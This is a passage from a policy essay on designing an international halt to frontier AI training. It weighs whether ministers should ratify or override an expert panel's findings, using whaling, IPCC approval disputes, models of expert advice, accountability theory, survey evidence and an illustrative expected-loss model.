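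The limit therefore ends by default. If every state had to agree, a government that wanted to resume training could reject the conditions, refuse the extension and wait for the five years to run out. Finke suggests that if unanimity looks unlikely, a chosen group of states could decide instead, so states outside the group would have no veto. He also acknowledges that developers who expected the limit to expire would prepare for that date, and that lobbyists would focus on it.

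A fixed limit on computation also becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a training run at the limit after five years would match one 243 times larger at the start. Their draft would slow this progress by restricting research on better algorithms. Without such restrictions, much of the danger could return before the states voted on lifting the halt.

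### Requiring both scientific and public approval

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against risks from advanced technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, along with "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. Scher and colleagues present their draft as one way to carry out such a ban, which they think could last for decades.

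The statement does not define either condition. Suppose consensus means agreement among 80 of 100 chosen scientists, and buy-in means approval by 60% of voters in a referendum. Because both conditions must be met, 21 scientists could keep the ban in place however many voters wanted to end it, and just over 40% of voters could do so even if every scientist considered superintelligence safe.

Whaling stayed banned because governments refused to lift the ban even after scientists had agreed on a method for setting catch limits. With AI, voters who wanted new medicines could also push to lift a halt while scientists still had doubts. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi reports that 64% of people polled by the statement's organisers agreed with it and 5% preferred the status quo. These figures show support for a ban, but not how many people would accept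 superintelligence once scientists called it safe.

Two vetoes make sense if resuming too early could cause human extinction, because people can correct a needless delay later. The public would also bear the risk, so its consent matters even if the scientists are right. The main objection is that a state may leave the agreement, as Japan left the IWC, if it sees no realistic way to end the halt. The IWC could survive Japan's departure because whales elsewhere kept their protection. If the United States or China left an AI agreement, the other would have little reason to stay.

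According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the American bill to ban superintelligence would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules for safe development. The pause could therefore end without a finding that any particular model was safe. A president could shorten it by having the regulator issue weak rules quickly, or prolong it by delaying the rules. The summary gives no condition for ending the ban on superintelligence itself.

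States could also require more approvals for larger steps. A small increase in the computation limit might need only the panel's finding and a majority of the council, with an automatic return to the old limit if new tests went badly. States could reserve the double requirement for superintelligence, where a mistake might leave nobody able to restore the halt.

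## How the prospect of a vote changes what experts report

A record of votes doesn't show which findings experts softened, postponed or never made because of how politicians might react. Governments can choose a panel's members, set its budget, edit its wording and decide when it reports. Some of this happens in public, as when the United States emptied the WTO's appeals body by blocking appointments. But experts who expect to lose a vote may also censor themselves, and outsiders can rarely tell whether experts held back a finding or lacked the evidence for it. Researchers have therefore built models of how experts would behave if they cared about the outcome and knew that others would make the final decision.

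### Choosing what will survive

In 1990 the political scientists John Ferejohn and Charles Shipan published a model of an agency that answers to a legislature. The agency sets a policy. A committee then decides whether to send the legislature a bill on the subject. If the committee sends one, the legislature enacts the policy it likes best. Everyone in the model knows what the others want and cares only about the resulting policy, and legislating takes no time or effort.

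Suppose 0 means never halting AI training and 10 means halting it at the slightest sign of danger. If the agency wants 9, the committee 5 and the legislature 3, the agency chooses 7. The committee likes 7 as much as 3, so it has no reason to send the legislature a bill that would lower the policy to 3, but it would send one if the agency chose 8. The threat of a vote therefore moves the policy from 9 to 7 without a vote taking place. If an election then moved the committee from 5 to 4, the agency would lower its choice to 5, even with no new evidence about AI.

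This makes records of overrides hard to interpret. According to student notes in Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, the two scholars argued in 1983 that an independent agency and one controlled by Congress usually look the same from outside, because agencies anticipate how Congress will react. Before 2025, Congress used the Congressional Review Act to cancel only about one rule in 5,000. That could be because rules are hard to override, but agencies may also have written rules they expected Congress to tolerate. Direct tests have not settled whether agencies respond to the sitting Congress. Student notes on a 2004 paper, in Wikisum's *Shipan*, mention conflicting results.

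An AI panel that behaved like this agency would report that a model had reached the trigger only when it expected enough ministers to agree. The ministers would never override its findings, and they might take this as proof of its good judgment. But a panel reports a fact, and it cannot offer a compromise between finding that a model can build its own successor and finding that it cannot. It can only adjust how much evidence it demands and how it describes its doubts. The agency model also leaves out professional pride and the fear of exposure. Experts who cleared a dangerous system to avoid losing a vote would have a lot to explain if somebody repeated the tests.

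### Why reports become vague

Experts who want a strong response can also exaggerate, and politicians who expect this will discount what they hear. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a sender who knows more than a receiver whose decision affects them both. The sender can report anything without penalty, and the receiver cannot check it. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender in effect divides the possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth.

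Suppose the danger from a model is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10. Ministers want restrictions that match the danger exactly, the panel wants them one point stricter, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants. If ministers believed exact numbers, the panel would report 6 when the truth was 5. The most precise report ministers can trust is whether the danger is below or above 3, and they respond by setting restrictions at the midpoint of the reported range, either 1.5 or 6.5. When the danger is exactly 3, the panel wants restrictions of 4, which is equally far from both responses. It therefore prefers the lower response when the danger is below 3 and the higher one when it is above 3, so it gains nothing by lying.

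If the panel wanted restrictions only half a point stricter than ministers did, it could credibly report three levels of danger. If it wanted them 2.5 points stricter or more, ministers would learn nothing from its reports. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that the receiver does better as the two sides' aims become more similar, provided both settle on the most informative way of communicating. This gives ministers a legitimate reason to appoint experts who share their values, but they would also appoint such experts if they wanted to control the findings.

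The analogy with an AI panel fails partly because a halt is a yes-or-no choice, so ministers don't need an exact number. Suppose they would stop training if they expected a danger of 6 or more, and the panel reports that the trigger has been reached whenever the danger is at least 4. The danger in those cases averages 7, so ministers uphold the finding, although they would have let some of those runs continue if they had known the exact danger. If the panel reported every danger above 1, the average would be only 5.5, and ministers would reject every finding, including those about the most dangerous models.

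The panel can also back up its report with test results. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with models in which the receiver can verify information, so the sender can withhold it but cannot lie. An AI panel would fall between the two, because others could check its test records but not its judgment about what they mean.

### Giving experts a reason to investigate

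Both models assume the experts are already informed. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, asked when experts would make the effort to become informed. In their model, a committee decides whether to do the work of learning exactly what different policies would do. The rest of the legislature sees whether the committee has done this work, but not what it found. The committee then proposes a bill.

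Under an open rule, the legislature can amend the bill freely. Members who suspect the committee of slanting its proposal will rewrite it, so the committee gains little from its research and often doesn't do any. Under a closed rule, the legislature must accept the bill as written or keep the existing policy. This gives the committee more influence and so more reason to investigate. The legislature may have to accept bills closer to the committee's aims than to its own, but it still gains overall unless those aims are extremely far apart or the research is prohibitively expensive.

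For an AI panel, this favours a vote on the whole finding, as in the base-closure procedure, over a vote on each part. A panel would have less reason to run expensive tests if it knew ministers could shorten a halt or narrow its scope at will. The comparison is loose, because testing is the panel's job and its members might do it well under any voting rule. They may lack access to the model rather than a reason to test it, and no voting rule provides that access.

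Having to persuade somebody can also improve research. Deimen and Szalay (2017) modelled an expert who chooses what to study and whose aims partly match the decision-maker's. An expert who makes the decision alone learns only which choice suits his own aims, but one who has to give advice may, under some conditions, gather information equally useful to both. In that case, the decision-maker does better by keeping the decision. A panel that needed ministers' votes might therefore study which uses of AI could continue during a halt, as the ozone panel studied substitutes.

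The two results are compatible, because politicians could keep the power to reject a finding but give up the power to rewrite it. The world's best-known scientific panel gives governments much more control than that.

### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research on climate change. Scientists write its long reports and a short "summary for policymakers" for each. Governments accept the full reports as a whole but approve the summaries line by line, and every government must agree. They can question the wording and the selection of findings, but according to GPS Daily's *IPCC must consider alternate policy views* (2014), they may not alter scientific facts or add statements that contradict the science.

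Governments influence the reports long before that session. They elect the IPCC's leaders, nominate authors and approve each report's outline, as *The Politics of Approval* describes. In the last two complete rounds of reports, 14 countries supplied 60% of the authors who drafted the summaries. De Pryck adds in *Governmental Approval* that some governments have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" in the outlines.

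In April 2014, representatives of 107 governments met in Berlin to approve a summary on mitigation, meaning ways to limit climate change. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) records what happened to the draft:

| Subject | Scientists' draft | Approved summary |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in emissions | Faster from 2000 to 2010 than in each of the previous three decades | Continued growth since 1970, with larger increases towards the end; a separate sentence kept the faster yearly rate after 2000 |
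| Fossil fuels | 80% of the growth from 2000 to 2010 | With industrial processes, about 78% of the growth since 1970, and a similar share after 2000 |
| Emissions by region and by countries' income | Four charts and several passages of text | Deleted, along with two references to chapters of the full report |
| Cuts needed by 2050 to keep greenhouse gases at a low level | 40–70% | Kept, with figures for less ambitious scenarios added |

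The fiercest dispute was over income. The authors had sorted countries into four income groups and argued that income explained emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed. Several developing countries objected that this ignored past emissions, most of which came from rich countries, and could increase the demands on developing countries in the coming climate negotiations. Third World Resurgence, a magazine sympathetic to their case, reported that the objecting countries also considered the method scientifically flawed. After days of talks without agreement, governments deleted the material.

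The section on international cooperation lost even more. Stavins (2014), in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken*, wrote that governments removed almost 75% of the text he had helped to draft, in a closed meeting that began at about 11 p.m. on the last Friday. Several delegates were climate negotiators, so they had to approve an assessment of their own work. Stavins called this an "irreconcilable conflict of interest". In Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, he added that governments had not questioned the scientific validity of what they cut.

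### Is it worth it?

The three co-chairs of the mitigation report answered Stavins in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014), pointing out that the authors had also agreed to the final text and that the full report was unchanged. One of them, Ottmar Edenhofer, denied that politicians had in effect written the summary. But he conceded in the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014) that he would have liked wider agreement, particularly on how well past climate policies had worked.

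The main argument for line-by-line approval is that governments come to see the text as their own, and should then find it hard to dispute in negotiations. De Pryck considers approval one of the main reasons for the IPCC's standing among policymakers, and notes that campaigners have used approved summaries as evidence in court. She also finds that most government comments make the text clearer.

Approving a summary does not always commit a government to its findings, however. After approving the IPCC's 2018 summary on 1.5°C of warming, the United States had the minutes record that approval did not mean endorsement of all its findings. Later that year it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a UN decision to "welcome" the report. Approval also does not ensure that politicians know what a summary contains. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* reports that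 British members of Parliament thought global emissions could peak later than the IPCC had found.

The evidence on self-censorship is mixed. De Pryck thinks authors may avoid statements that governments have marked as unacceptable, but sometimes choose to fight for them. Before a 2013 report was approved, authors heard that some governments disliked the idea of a carbon budget, a limit on the total carbon dioxide that humanity can emit. According to *Changing climate change*, they responded by making sure they could support every sentence in their chapter. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the idea, but it stayed in the summary.

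Governments would have to enforce a halt, so their ownership of a finding could matter more for AI than for climate science. But under the IPCC's rules, one government could hold up approval until the others agreed to delete the paragraph about a model from a company in its country.

### Timing and money

Since 2025, governments have obstructed whole reports as well as edited them. That October, they failed to agree on a summary of the UN Environment Programme's *Global Environment Outlook*. eNCA's *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report* says this had never happened before. Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels, and other countries objected to passages on gender, conflict and subsidies. Robert Watson, who co-chaired the report, said the Americans joined only at the end, by teleconference, and rejected most of it. Power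 Shift Africa's *EXPOSED* reports that the scientists refused to weaken their findings. The full report appeared in December without a summary.

Countries in the IPCC disagree about when its next three main reports should appear. Many want all three before countries review their progress under the Paris Agreement in 2028. At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, they failed for the sixth time to agree on a timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). They also failed to agree on a budget, which left the IPCC in a "serious funding crisis". Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four timetables still under discussion. The last report would appear in September 2028 under the fastest and in July 2029 under the slowest.

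Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya resisted the faster schedule, arguing that more time would protect scientific rigour and let more countries take part. Critics of the schedule also say that fitting the science to a political deadline would itself politicise it. These concerns are reasonable, but a report that arrives after the review cannot influence it.

On 4 December governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but again postponed a decision on the report timetable, this time until their next in-person meeting (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that they needed to decide by the end of 2026 for the reports to be ready in 2028. An AI panel that needed governments' permission to publish would be far more vulnerable to such delays, because a six-week delay could outlast the training run.

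### Protecting the finding

Publishing the finding before the vote has the most evidence behind it. The deletions in Berlin left the full report and its longer technical summary unchanged, so anyone could compare them with what governments approved. The *Global Environment Outlook* came out even though governments had rejected its summary. Politicians can still disregard published advice, as when the parties to the Montreal Protocol provisionally approved methyl bromide for uses that a report published a month earlier had recommended against. A published finding may also reach few readers, since IPCC authors assume that few people outside their field read a whole chapter. An AI panel could publish a one-page finding in its own words, leaving out details that would help somebody misuse the model.

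The case for fixed terms is weaker. The IPCC's leaders serve for a full report cycle, about six years, and governments have put pressure on the text, the timetable and the budget instead. The WTO's judges also had fixed terms, but these were renewable, which gave the United States its first chance to apply pressure. A single long term would have removed that chance, but it would not have stopped the United States from later refusing to fill empty seats. Neither example shows whether experts with secure jobs report more frankly.

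In 1991, governments agreed that the IPCC should record differing views on request. Governments have used this rule to protect themselves. Thirteen recorded reservations about the income groups in 2014, and at the next session Saudi Arabia wanted presentations of the technical summary to mention those reservations, according to the IPCC's minutes. Experts' dissent has had less effect. In the 1990s, some authors dissociated themselves from a summary after governments changed a passage on the economic value of a human life, but the Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not mention any reversal. A threat to resign worked better. When governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice later in 2014, the authors threatened to leave, and the two sides reached agreement the next day. The authors were volunteers, which made the threat easier to make.

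There is almost no evidence on the effect of requiring written reasons for rejection. The fisheries organisation NAFO makes members explain their objections, but it is unclear whether they object less as a result. In Berlin, delegates were candid about their motives only in private, so a duty to publish reasons might have embarrassed some of them. But the dispute over the IPCC's timetable suggests that a government can usually find a respectable reason. The duty would be more useful if ministers had to identify the test or inference they rejected, because the panel could then answer them.

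Separating the staff who make the finding from those who recommend what to do has worked in part. When American officials exempted oil drilling from the Endangered Species Act in 2026, they did not have to change the biologists' finding about Rice's whale, because a different body made the decision. Edenhofer wants a similar division for climate policy, with scientists as mapmakers and politicians as navigators. In Berlin, though, governments fought over the findings themselves, because a chart of emissions by income already suggested who should pay. The problem is worse with a halt trigger. If a finding stops training unless ministers vote it down, opponents of the halt will try to influence the finding, even if other staff write the recommendation.

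### Pressure from AI companies

Representatives of the oil and coal industries attended the session that approved the IPCC's first summary in 1990, and could suggest wording. During the next round, a co-chair asked such observers to leave the discussion to governments. Even so, according to news reports collected in Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find*, delegates from countries that produce fossil fuels and meat obtained changes in March 2023 that contradicted the evidence. Excluding AI companies from a panel's meetings would likewise do little to keep their interests out if their home governments could edit the panel's findings.

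AI companies would also have a power over an expert panel that oil companies lack over the IPCC, which works from published research. An AI panel would need unreleased models, internal test results and help from the engineers who built the models. A company could offer an early version of its model, allow only a few days for testing, or explain away a worrying result. Crawford and Sobel's problem would then arise twice, because the company would be vague with the panel before the panel was vague with ministers. A panel that needed a company's cooperation for its next test might also soften its current finding.

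Models of verifiable information support the idea, taken earlier from nuclear safeguards, of halting a run that experts cannot check. If the panel treats every missing result as a bad one, a company with good results has a reason to reveal them, so a withheld result becomes evidence of danger. This works only if the panel knows that the result exists. A company could otherwise avoid bad news by never running the test, so an agreement would also need a fixed list of tests. The rule would cause some false alarms, for instance when equipment breaks down.

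Jobs are harder to regulate. Few employers do frontier research, so an expert who helps halt a company's training run may be giving up a future salary there. Besides disclosure rules like those of the methyl bromide committee, the panel could bar members for a year or two from joining a company they have judged. Longer bans would discourage many of the best candidates from serving, and higher pay would only partly make up for that.

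## What political control adds to accountability

A single long term, a protected budget and the right to publish make a panel's members hard to pressure, but they also make the panel hard to control. The usual argument for a political vote is that it supplies that control. Accountability has three parts. Someone entitled to authorise the decision must do so, the people who make it must give reasons, and someone must be able to punish or replace them if they decide badly.

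A vote on an expert panel's finding adds less accountability than one might expect. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, Grant and Keohane (2005) treat accountability as coming after the fact, when others judge what officials have done against a standard and sanctions follow if it falls short. They call a rule that requires someone else's consent beforehand a check. The American president's veto is a check, for example, while Congress's power to impeach the president is a form of accountability. By this definition, ministers who vote down a finding have checked the panel without holding it to account.

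Authorisation gains the most. If five of the nine ministers confirm a halt, the company can no longer complain that unelected testers imposed it.

Political control does little to ensure that decisions are explained unless politicians are required to give reasons. The House of Representatives reversed the decision on Jagdish Chadha's deportation without a debate, and the Endangered Species Committee exempted oil drilling in about fifteen minutes. Ministers could likewise vote on an AI panel's findings without explaining why, even though the panel would have to defend its tests in writing.

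A vote to ratify or override the experts' finding doesn't punish experts who were careless or dishonest. It does give voters a politician to blame for the outcome, but this is useful only if they can find out how that politician voted and then act on it.

### To whom the panel answers

Grant and Keohane distinguish two views of who may call the powerful to account. Under the "delegation" view, it is the people who gave them their power, and under the "participation" view, it is the people their decisions affect. A democratic election satisfies both views, because the same people grant the power and live with the results. Across borders, these can be different people. Joseph Stiglitz, then chief economist of the World Bank, had to resign after antagonising the American government. Grant and Keohane consider this proper under the delegation view, since governments created the Bank and pay for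 it. But his resignation did nothing for the poor people whom the Bank's policies affect most.

An AI panel would answer to the nine governments on the first view and to nearly everyone on earth on the second. The second is hard to put into practice. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected gave people a right to take part, anyone who buys petrol could join OPEC's meetings. They also doubt that a world public exists. In surveys from the 1990s covering 70 countries, only 15% of people identified mainly with their continent or the world.

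Delegating power to a panel does not settle what the panel owes the governments that created it. An employee should do what the employer wants, but a judge, who also holds delegated power, sometimes has a duty to refuse what the people who granted it want. A panel that reports facts is closer to the judge. The agreement could therefore let governments remove members for hiding a result or skipping a required test, but never for a finding they disliked.

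Without such a standard, accountability and pressure are hard to tell apart. Grant and Keohane list seven ways of holding organisations to account, including supervision by member states and control of the budget. The United States used both against the WTO's judges, and its campaign could be called either accountability or pressure.

### The case for independent experts

Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, argues that independent agencies can be legitimate even though they are unelected. Politicians have short time horizons and cannot bind their successors, so others have little reason to believe their promises. Politicians can make a promise credible by handing the decision to someone they do not control.

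The panel's independence matters most between countries, where no government can force another to keep its word. In Majone's example, governments agree to fine polluters, but each is tempted to go easy on its own firms, and the others cannot easily tell. The United States and China would have the same worry about a halt, since each could expect the other to vote in its own company's favor. An independent panel would ease that worry unless governments voted on every finding.

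Majone relies on narrow mandates and procedure in place of elections. A narrow mandate lets outsiders compare an agency's results with its task. On procedure, he calls a duty to give reasons the simplest and most effective improvement, because critics, other experts and courts can then examine those reasons.

Grant and Keohane cite the political theorist Robert Dahl among democratic critics who see a stark choice between giving up some benefits of international cooperation and accepting rule by organisations that voters cannot control. Their objection to such rule is especially strong when a decision makes some people poorer to protect others, as a halt to AI training would.

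Majone concedes that when an agency's decision has large effects outside its own field, it creates conflicts of values that "only electorally accountable policy-makers should resolve". He therefore accepts that politicians may override experts, provided they do it openly and the procedure is "neither too easy nor too difficult". His argument applies to a finding that stops AI training, since few technical findings would have larger effects.

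Majone's model is German merger control. If the Federal Cartel Office forbids a merger, the companies can appeal to the economics minister, who weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to the whole economy. The minister must first obtain the opinion of a second independent body, the Monopoly Commission. Ministers rarely override the office, because everyone can see who did it. One minister overrode it to let Daimler-Benz merge with MBB, and disregarded the commission's president as well. At the other extreme, governments can change the status of the European Central Bank only by unanimously amending a treaty, with minor exceptions. Majone thinks the bank's designers could have made it more accountable.

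By this standard, overriding a finding is too easy under the US-China draft, where either government can do it without giving reasons, and too hard under the WTO's negative consensus rule, where every member must agree to it.

### From a voter to a vote on the council

The democratic case for a vote by states depends on a chain of delegation that weakens voters' control at each step. In the United States, voters elect a president, the president chooses a cabinet secretary, the secretary instructs a delegate, and the delegate votes on the finding.

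Voters choose a president for many reasons, so someone who opposed the delegate's vote on AI may still vote for the president because of taxes. The election may also come three years later. Voters also need to know what the delegate did. EU ministers set fishing quotas in closed talks, and a body that decides by consensus leaves no record of who gave way. If the AI council voted in secret, a minister could misreport their vote to the public.

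A majority of states can also represent a minority of voters. Suppose the nine states have equal populations, and each government won half the votes in its last election. Five governments could then decide the matter with the backing of 28% of voters. If the states differ in size, the share could be much smaller. A veto makes this worse, because one government can decide for people who cannot vote it out.

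| | National legislature | Council of the United States and China | Assembly of all states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the members represent | One country's citizens | About a fifth of the world's people | Nearly everyone, at least formally |
| Can the public see who voted how? | Yes, if the law requires a recorded vote | Only if the two governments allow it | Yes, unless it decides by consensus |
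| Who can punish a bad decision? | Voters, at the next election | American voters, indirectly | Voters in democracies, though a single state's vote rarely decides |
| Who has little or no say? | Everyone abroad | About four fifths of the world's people | People in large states, and those who cannot remove their government |

A national legislature is the most directly accountable body, but only to its own citizens. Congress could override a halt to help an American company, and people in Kenya would share the danger without having a vote. Grant and Keohane warn that stronger democracy at home can work against people abroad. Because rich countries are generally more democratic than poor ones, relying on domestic democracy could widen the gap between them.

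The council of the United States and China would leave out most of humanity. Of the people it included, only Americans, about 4% of the world's population, could vote out the leaders who instruct its delegates, because Chinese citizens do not choose their national leaders in competitive elections.

A universal assembly includes every government but represents people very unequally. The UN General Assembly has 193 members with one vote each. Its 129 smallest members hold two thirds of the votes but have less than a tenth of the world's population. An assembly of that size would also struggle to meet and decide before a six-week training run ended.

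All three bodies can authorise a halt in some sense, but only the legislature gives the people it represents a realistic chance to punish a bad vote. Of the three, it also represents the fewest of the people affected.

### What people accept

Surveys can show whether people see a decision as legitimate, which affects how readily they comply with it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents saw pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. They chose proposals that put safety before innovation 12 percentage points more often than proposals that did the reverse. They also preferred governments to companies and international rules to national ones, but only by about three points each.

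The preference for international rules did not hold in the two countries that matter most for a halt. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask whether experts or politicians should decide.

Most experiments on that question concern subjects other than AI. In 2017, researchers asked 7,357 people in seven European countries to choose between two ways of settling an issue such as immigration, pensions or climate policy. People chose a process 9 percentage points more often when independent experts designed the policy instead of the national government, and 9 points more often when experts oversaw it instead of a parliamentary committee. Whether experts or parliament made the final decision had no significant effect, except on climate policy, where letting experts decide raised support by 7.5 points.

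These results are about equally consistent with a design in which ministers vote on a panel's finding and one in which the panel decides alone, so they are weak evidence that the public would insist on a vote.

People also trust some kinds of experts more than others. In early 2025, 2,546 people in Finland rated how likely invented reports were to be true, on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated reports from university researchers 8 points higher than reports from the government, but rated think tank reports no higher than government ones. Peresman, Larsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 7,500 people in five countries for *Do Populists Listen to Expertise?* and found populists less willing to accept expert advice in general.

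An open dispute between experts and politicians seems to reduce trust in the experts. Mazepus and Rimkutė (2026), in *Bureaucratic Responsiveness and Legitimacy*, told 1,519 people in Finland and Slovakia about the European Food Safety Authority's advice on storing aged meat. Those who also read that the national parliament wanted the advice changed rated the agency's legitimacy at about 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.64 in a group that read nothing about a dispute. Whether the agency gave in or refused made no significant difference.

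The researchers had not registered the comparison with the group that saw no dispute, and a dispute about meat is mild. If the result carries over, an AI panel would lose some standing whenever ministers challenged it, and could not regain it just by showing independence. Support from the World Health Organization and other foreign agencies raised the food agency's rating by 0.2 points, but the effect was no longer significant once Mazepus and Rimkutė accounted for differences between the two countries.

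How an international body works also affects people's confidence in it. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some first read a sentence praising one feature of the UN or the International Monetary Fund. On a scale from 0 to 10, confidence rose by 0.46 among those who read that the body decided efficiently, 0.43 among those who read that it met in public, and 0.26 among those who read that all members had an equal say.

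A slow or secret vote could therefore reduce the acceptance it was meant to win for an AI council. The effects varied by subject, though. None was significant for climate policy, and nobody knows which subject AI resembles. Dellmuth and colleagues also cite Tana Johnson's finding that international bodies lose legitimacy when they give major states a special say, as a council of two would.

Acceptance and accountability can move in opposite directions. The Finnish respondents also rated a proposal to ban lawful demonstrations, which would restrict democratic rights. They disliked it, but found it 4.5 points more acceptable when it came from university researchers, whom voters cannot remove, than when it came from the government. In the experiment on meat, people thought less of an agency when a parliament questioned its advice, although such questioning is part of holding an agency to account.

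### Accountability without a vote on each finding

Politicians could keep much of their control without voting on every finding. They could approve the trigger in advance, review the panel's record every few years, and let companies appeal to a court.

If legislators approve the trigger for a halt in advance, they authorise the halt before they know which company it would hurt, so they have less reason to protect anyone. But the panel would still have to interpret the trigger, and legislators cannot foresee every situation, such as a rival outside the agreement being weeks away from building the same model. A parliament elected later would also inherit a trigger it had never approved. Requiring renewal every few years would address that, but the trigger could lapse.

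Periodic review comes closest to accountability in Grant and Keohane's sense. Reviewers could examine several findings together, compare them with later tests and replace members who had done poor work. Such review works better for false alarms than for missed dangers. A company that lost a training run would make sure the reviewers heard about it, whereas a halt that prevented a disaster might look like one that prevented nothing. Experts who feared the review could become too reluctant to order a halt, and replacing them after they missed a catastrophic danger would be too late to prevent the harm.

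A court can enforce the duty to give reasons. Majone, in *The Rise of the Regulatory State in Europe*, considers judicial review an especially important control on agencies. But the right to appeal has to come with a duty to explain. Majone quotes the economist Cento Veljanovski, who observed that English law encouraged regulators to say little because courts could not review unstated reasons.

Courts can also hear people who have no vote. An AI agreement could let someone whose government has no seat on the council challenge a decision to resume training. But judges should not decide whether the benefits of a halt outweigh its harms, so an appeal would leave that question open.

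The need for a separate vote therefore depends on how much training the finding would stop. Legislators can reasonably accept in advance the losses from pausing one training run for thirty days. But the losses from stopping all frontier training indefinitely are too large and too hard to predict for a general approval given years earlier to cover. A vote before such a halt became permanent would be easier to justify, with each government's position and reasons publicly recorded.

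## Weighing delay against error, with numbers

A simple model of expected losses shows when a political vote prevents more loss by blocking needless halts than it causes by allowing dangerous training to continue. Nobody has measured the inputs for AI, so the values below are illustrative.

| Input | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that a training run is truly dangerous | 0.1 |
| *s* | Chance that the experts detect a real danger | 0.9 |
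| *f* | Chance that they raise a false alarm about a safe run | 0.1 |
| *a* | Chance that politicians uphold a true finding | 0.8 |
| *b* | Chance that politicians uphold a false finding | 0.4 |
| *h* | Chance that the harm occurs while politicians decide | 0.05 |
| *k* | Share of a needless halt's cost that falls before politicians lift it | 0.1 |
| *M* | Loss from a danger that nobody halts | Not fixed |
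| *C* | Cost of a needless halt | Not fixed |

*M* and *C* need no values of their own, because only the ratio between them affects the choice of design.

### Each design against an automatic halt

Of 1,000 hypothetical training runs, 100 are dangerous. The experts detect 90 of the dangerous runs and raise false alarms about 90 of the 900 safe ones, so half of their findings of danger are wrong. If every such finding stops training automatically, the needless halts cause a total loss of 90*C*, where *C* is the loss from one needless halt.

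Under ratification, politicians uphold 72 of the 90 true findings. In 5% of those cases the harm occurs before they vote, so the halt comes in time for only about 68 runs, and the other 21.6 (on average) each cause a loss of *M*. Politicians also reject 54 of the 90 false findings, which saves 54*C*. Ratification therefore beats an automatic halt only if 54*C* is more than 21.6*M*, or *C* > 0.4*M*. In general, the condition is:

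(1 − *p*)*f*(1 − *b*)*C* > *ps*[1 − *a*(1 − *h*)]*M*

The left side is the expected saving when politicians reject false alarms, and the right side is the expected loss when they reject true findings or uphold them too late.

Under override, the halt starts at once, so nothing happens during the wait and *h* drops out. But a needless halt costs something even if politicians lift it. The condition becomes:

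(1 − *p*)*f*(1 − *b*)(1 − *k*)*C* > *ps*(1 − *a*)*M*

With the same *a* and *b*, an override vote beats an automatic halt if *C* is above about 0.37*M*. But *a* and *b* would probably change, because under override a divided or distracted body leaves a finding in place. If this inertia raises *a* to 0.95 and *b* to 0.7, the threshold falls to about 0.19*M*. Politicians then correct fewer false alarms, but they also reject very few true findings.

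The table gives the expected loss from 1,000 runs, in multiples of *M*. It leaves out the ten dangers that the experts miss, which would add 10*M* to the loss under every design.

| Design | *C* = 0.1*M* | *C* = 0.5*M* | *C* = *M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic halt | 9.0 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Ratification | 25.2 | 39.6 | 57.6 |
| Override, same votes as ratification | 22.1 | 38.7 | 59.4 |
| Override with inertia | 11.1 | 37.4 | 70.2 |
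| No halts at all | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

If override is subject to inertia, an automatic halt is best when *C* is below 0.19*M*, override from there to about 0.58*M*, and ratification from 0.58*M* to 1.9*M*. Above 1.9*M*, governments would do better to ignore the experts. The designs differ by less than a quarter in the middle column, so a government that thinks a needless halt is about half as bad as an unhalted danger has little reason to argue over the default.

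### Votes that do not track the truth

These results depend on politicians upholding true findings more often than false ones. If they instead upheld 60% of all findings, true or false, and decided instantly, then compared with an automatic halt, the vote would avoid 36 needless halts but let 36 dangers through. That would be an improvement only if *C* is greater than *M*, and in that case ignoring every finding would do better still. A vote that upholds true and false findings at the same rate is therefore never the best of the three options.

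Politicians may struggle to tell the difference if they cannot see the evidence. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain what it meant. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but a minister who read them would have had to take them largely on trust.

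An AI agreement could let ministers or their advisers see such evidence in confidence and give them more time. Suppose an extra month of study cut *b* from 0.4 to 0.2 and raised *h* from 0.05 to 0.1. Under ratification, the longer wait would be worthwhile if *C* were above 0.2*M*. If *C* were lower, the extra danger would outweigh the better judgment.

### Which inputs matter most

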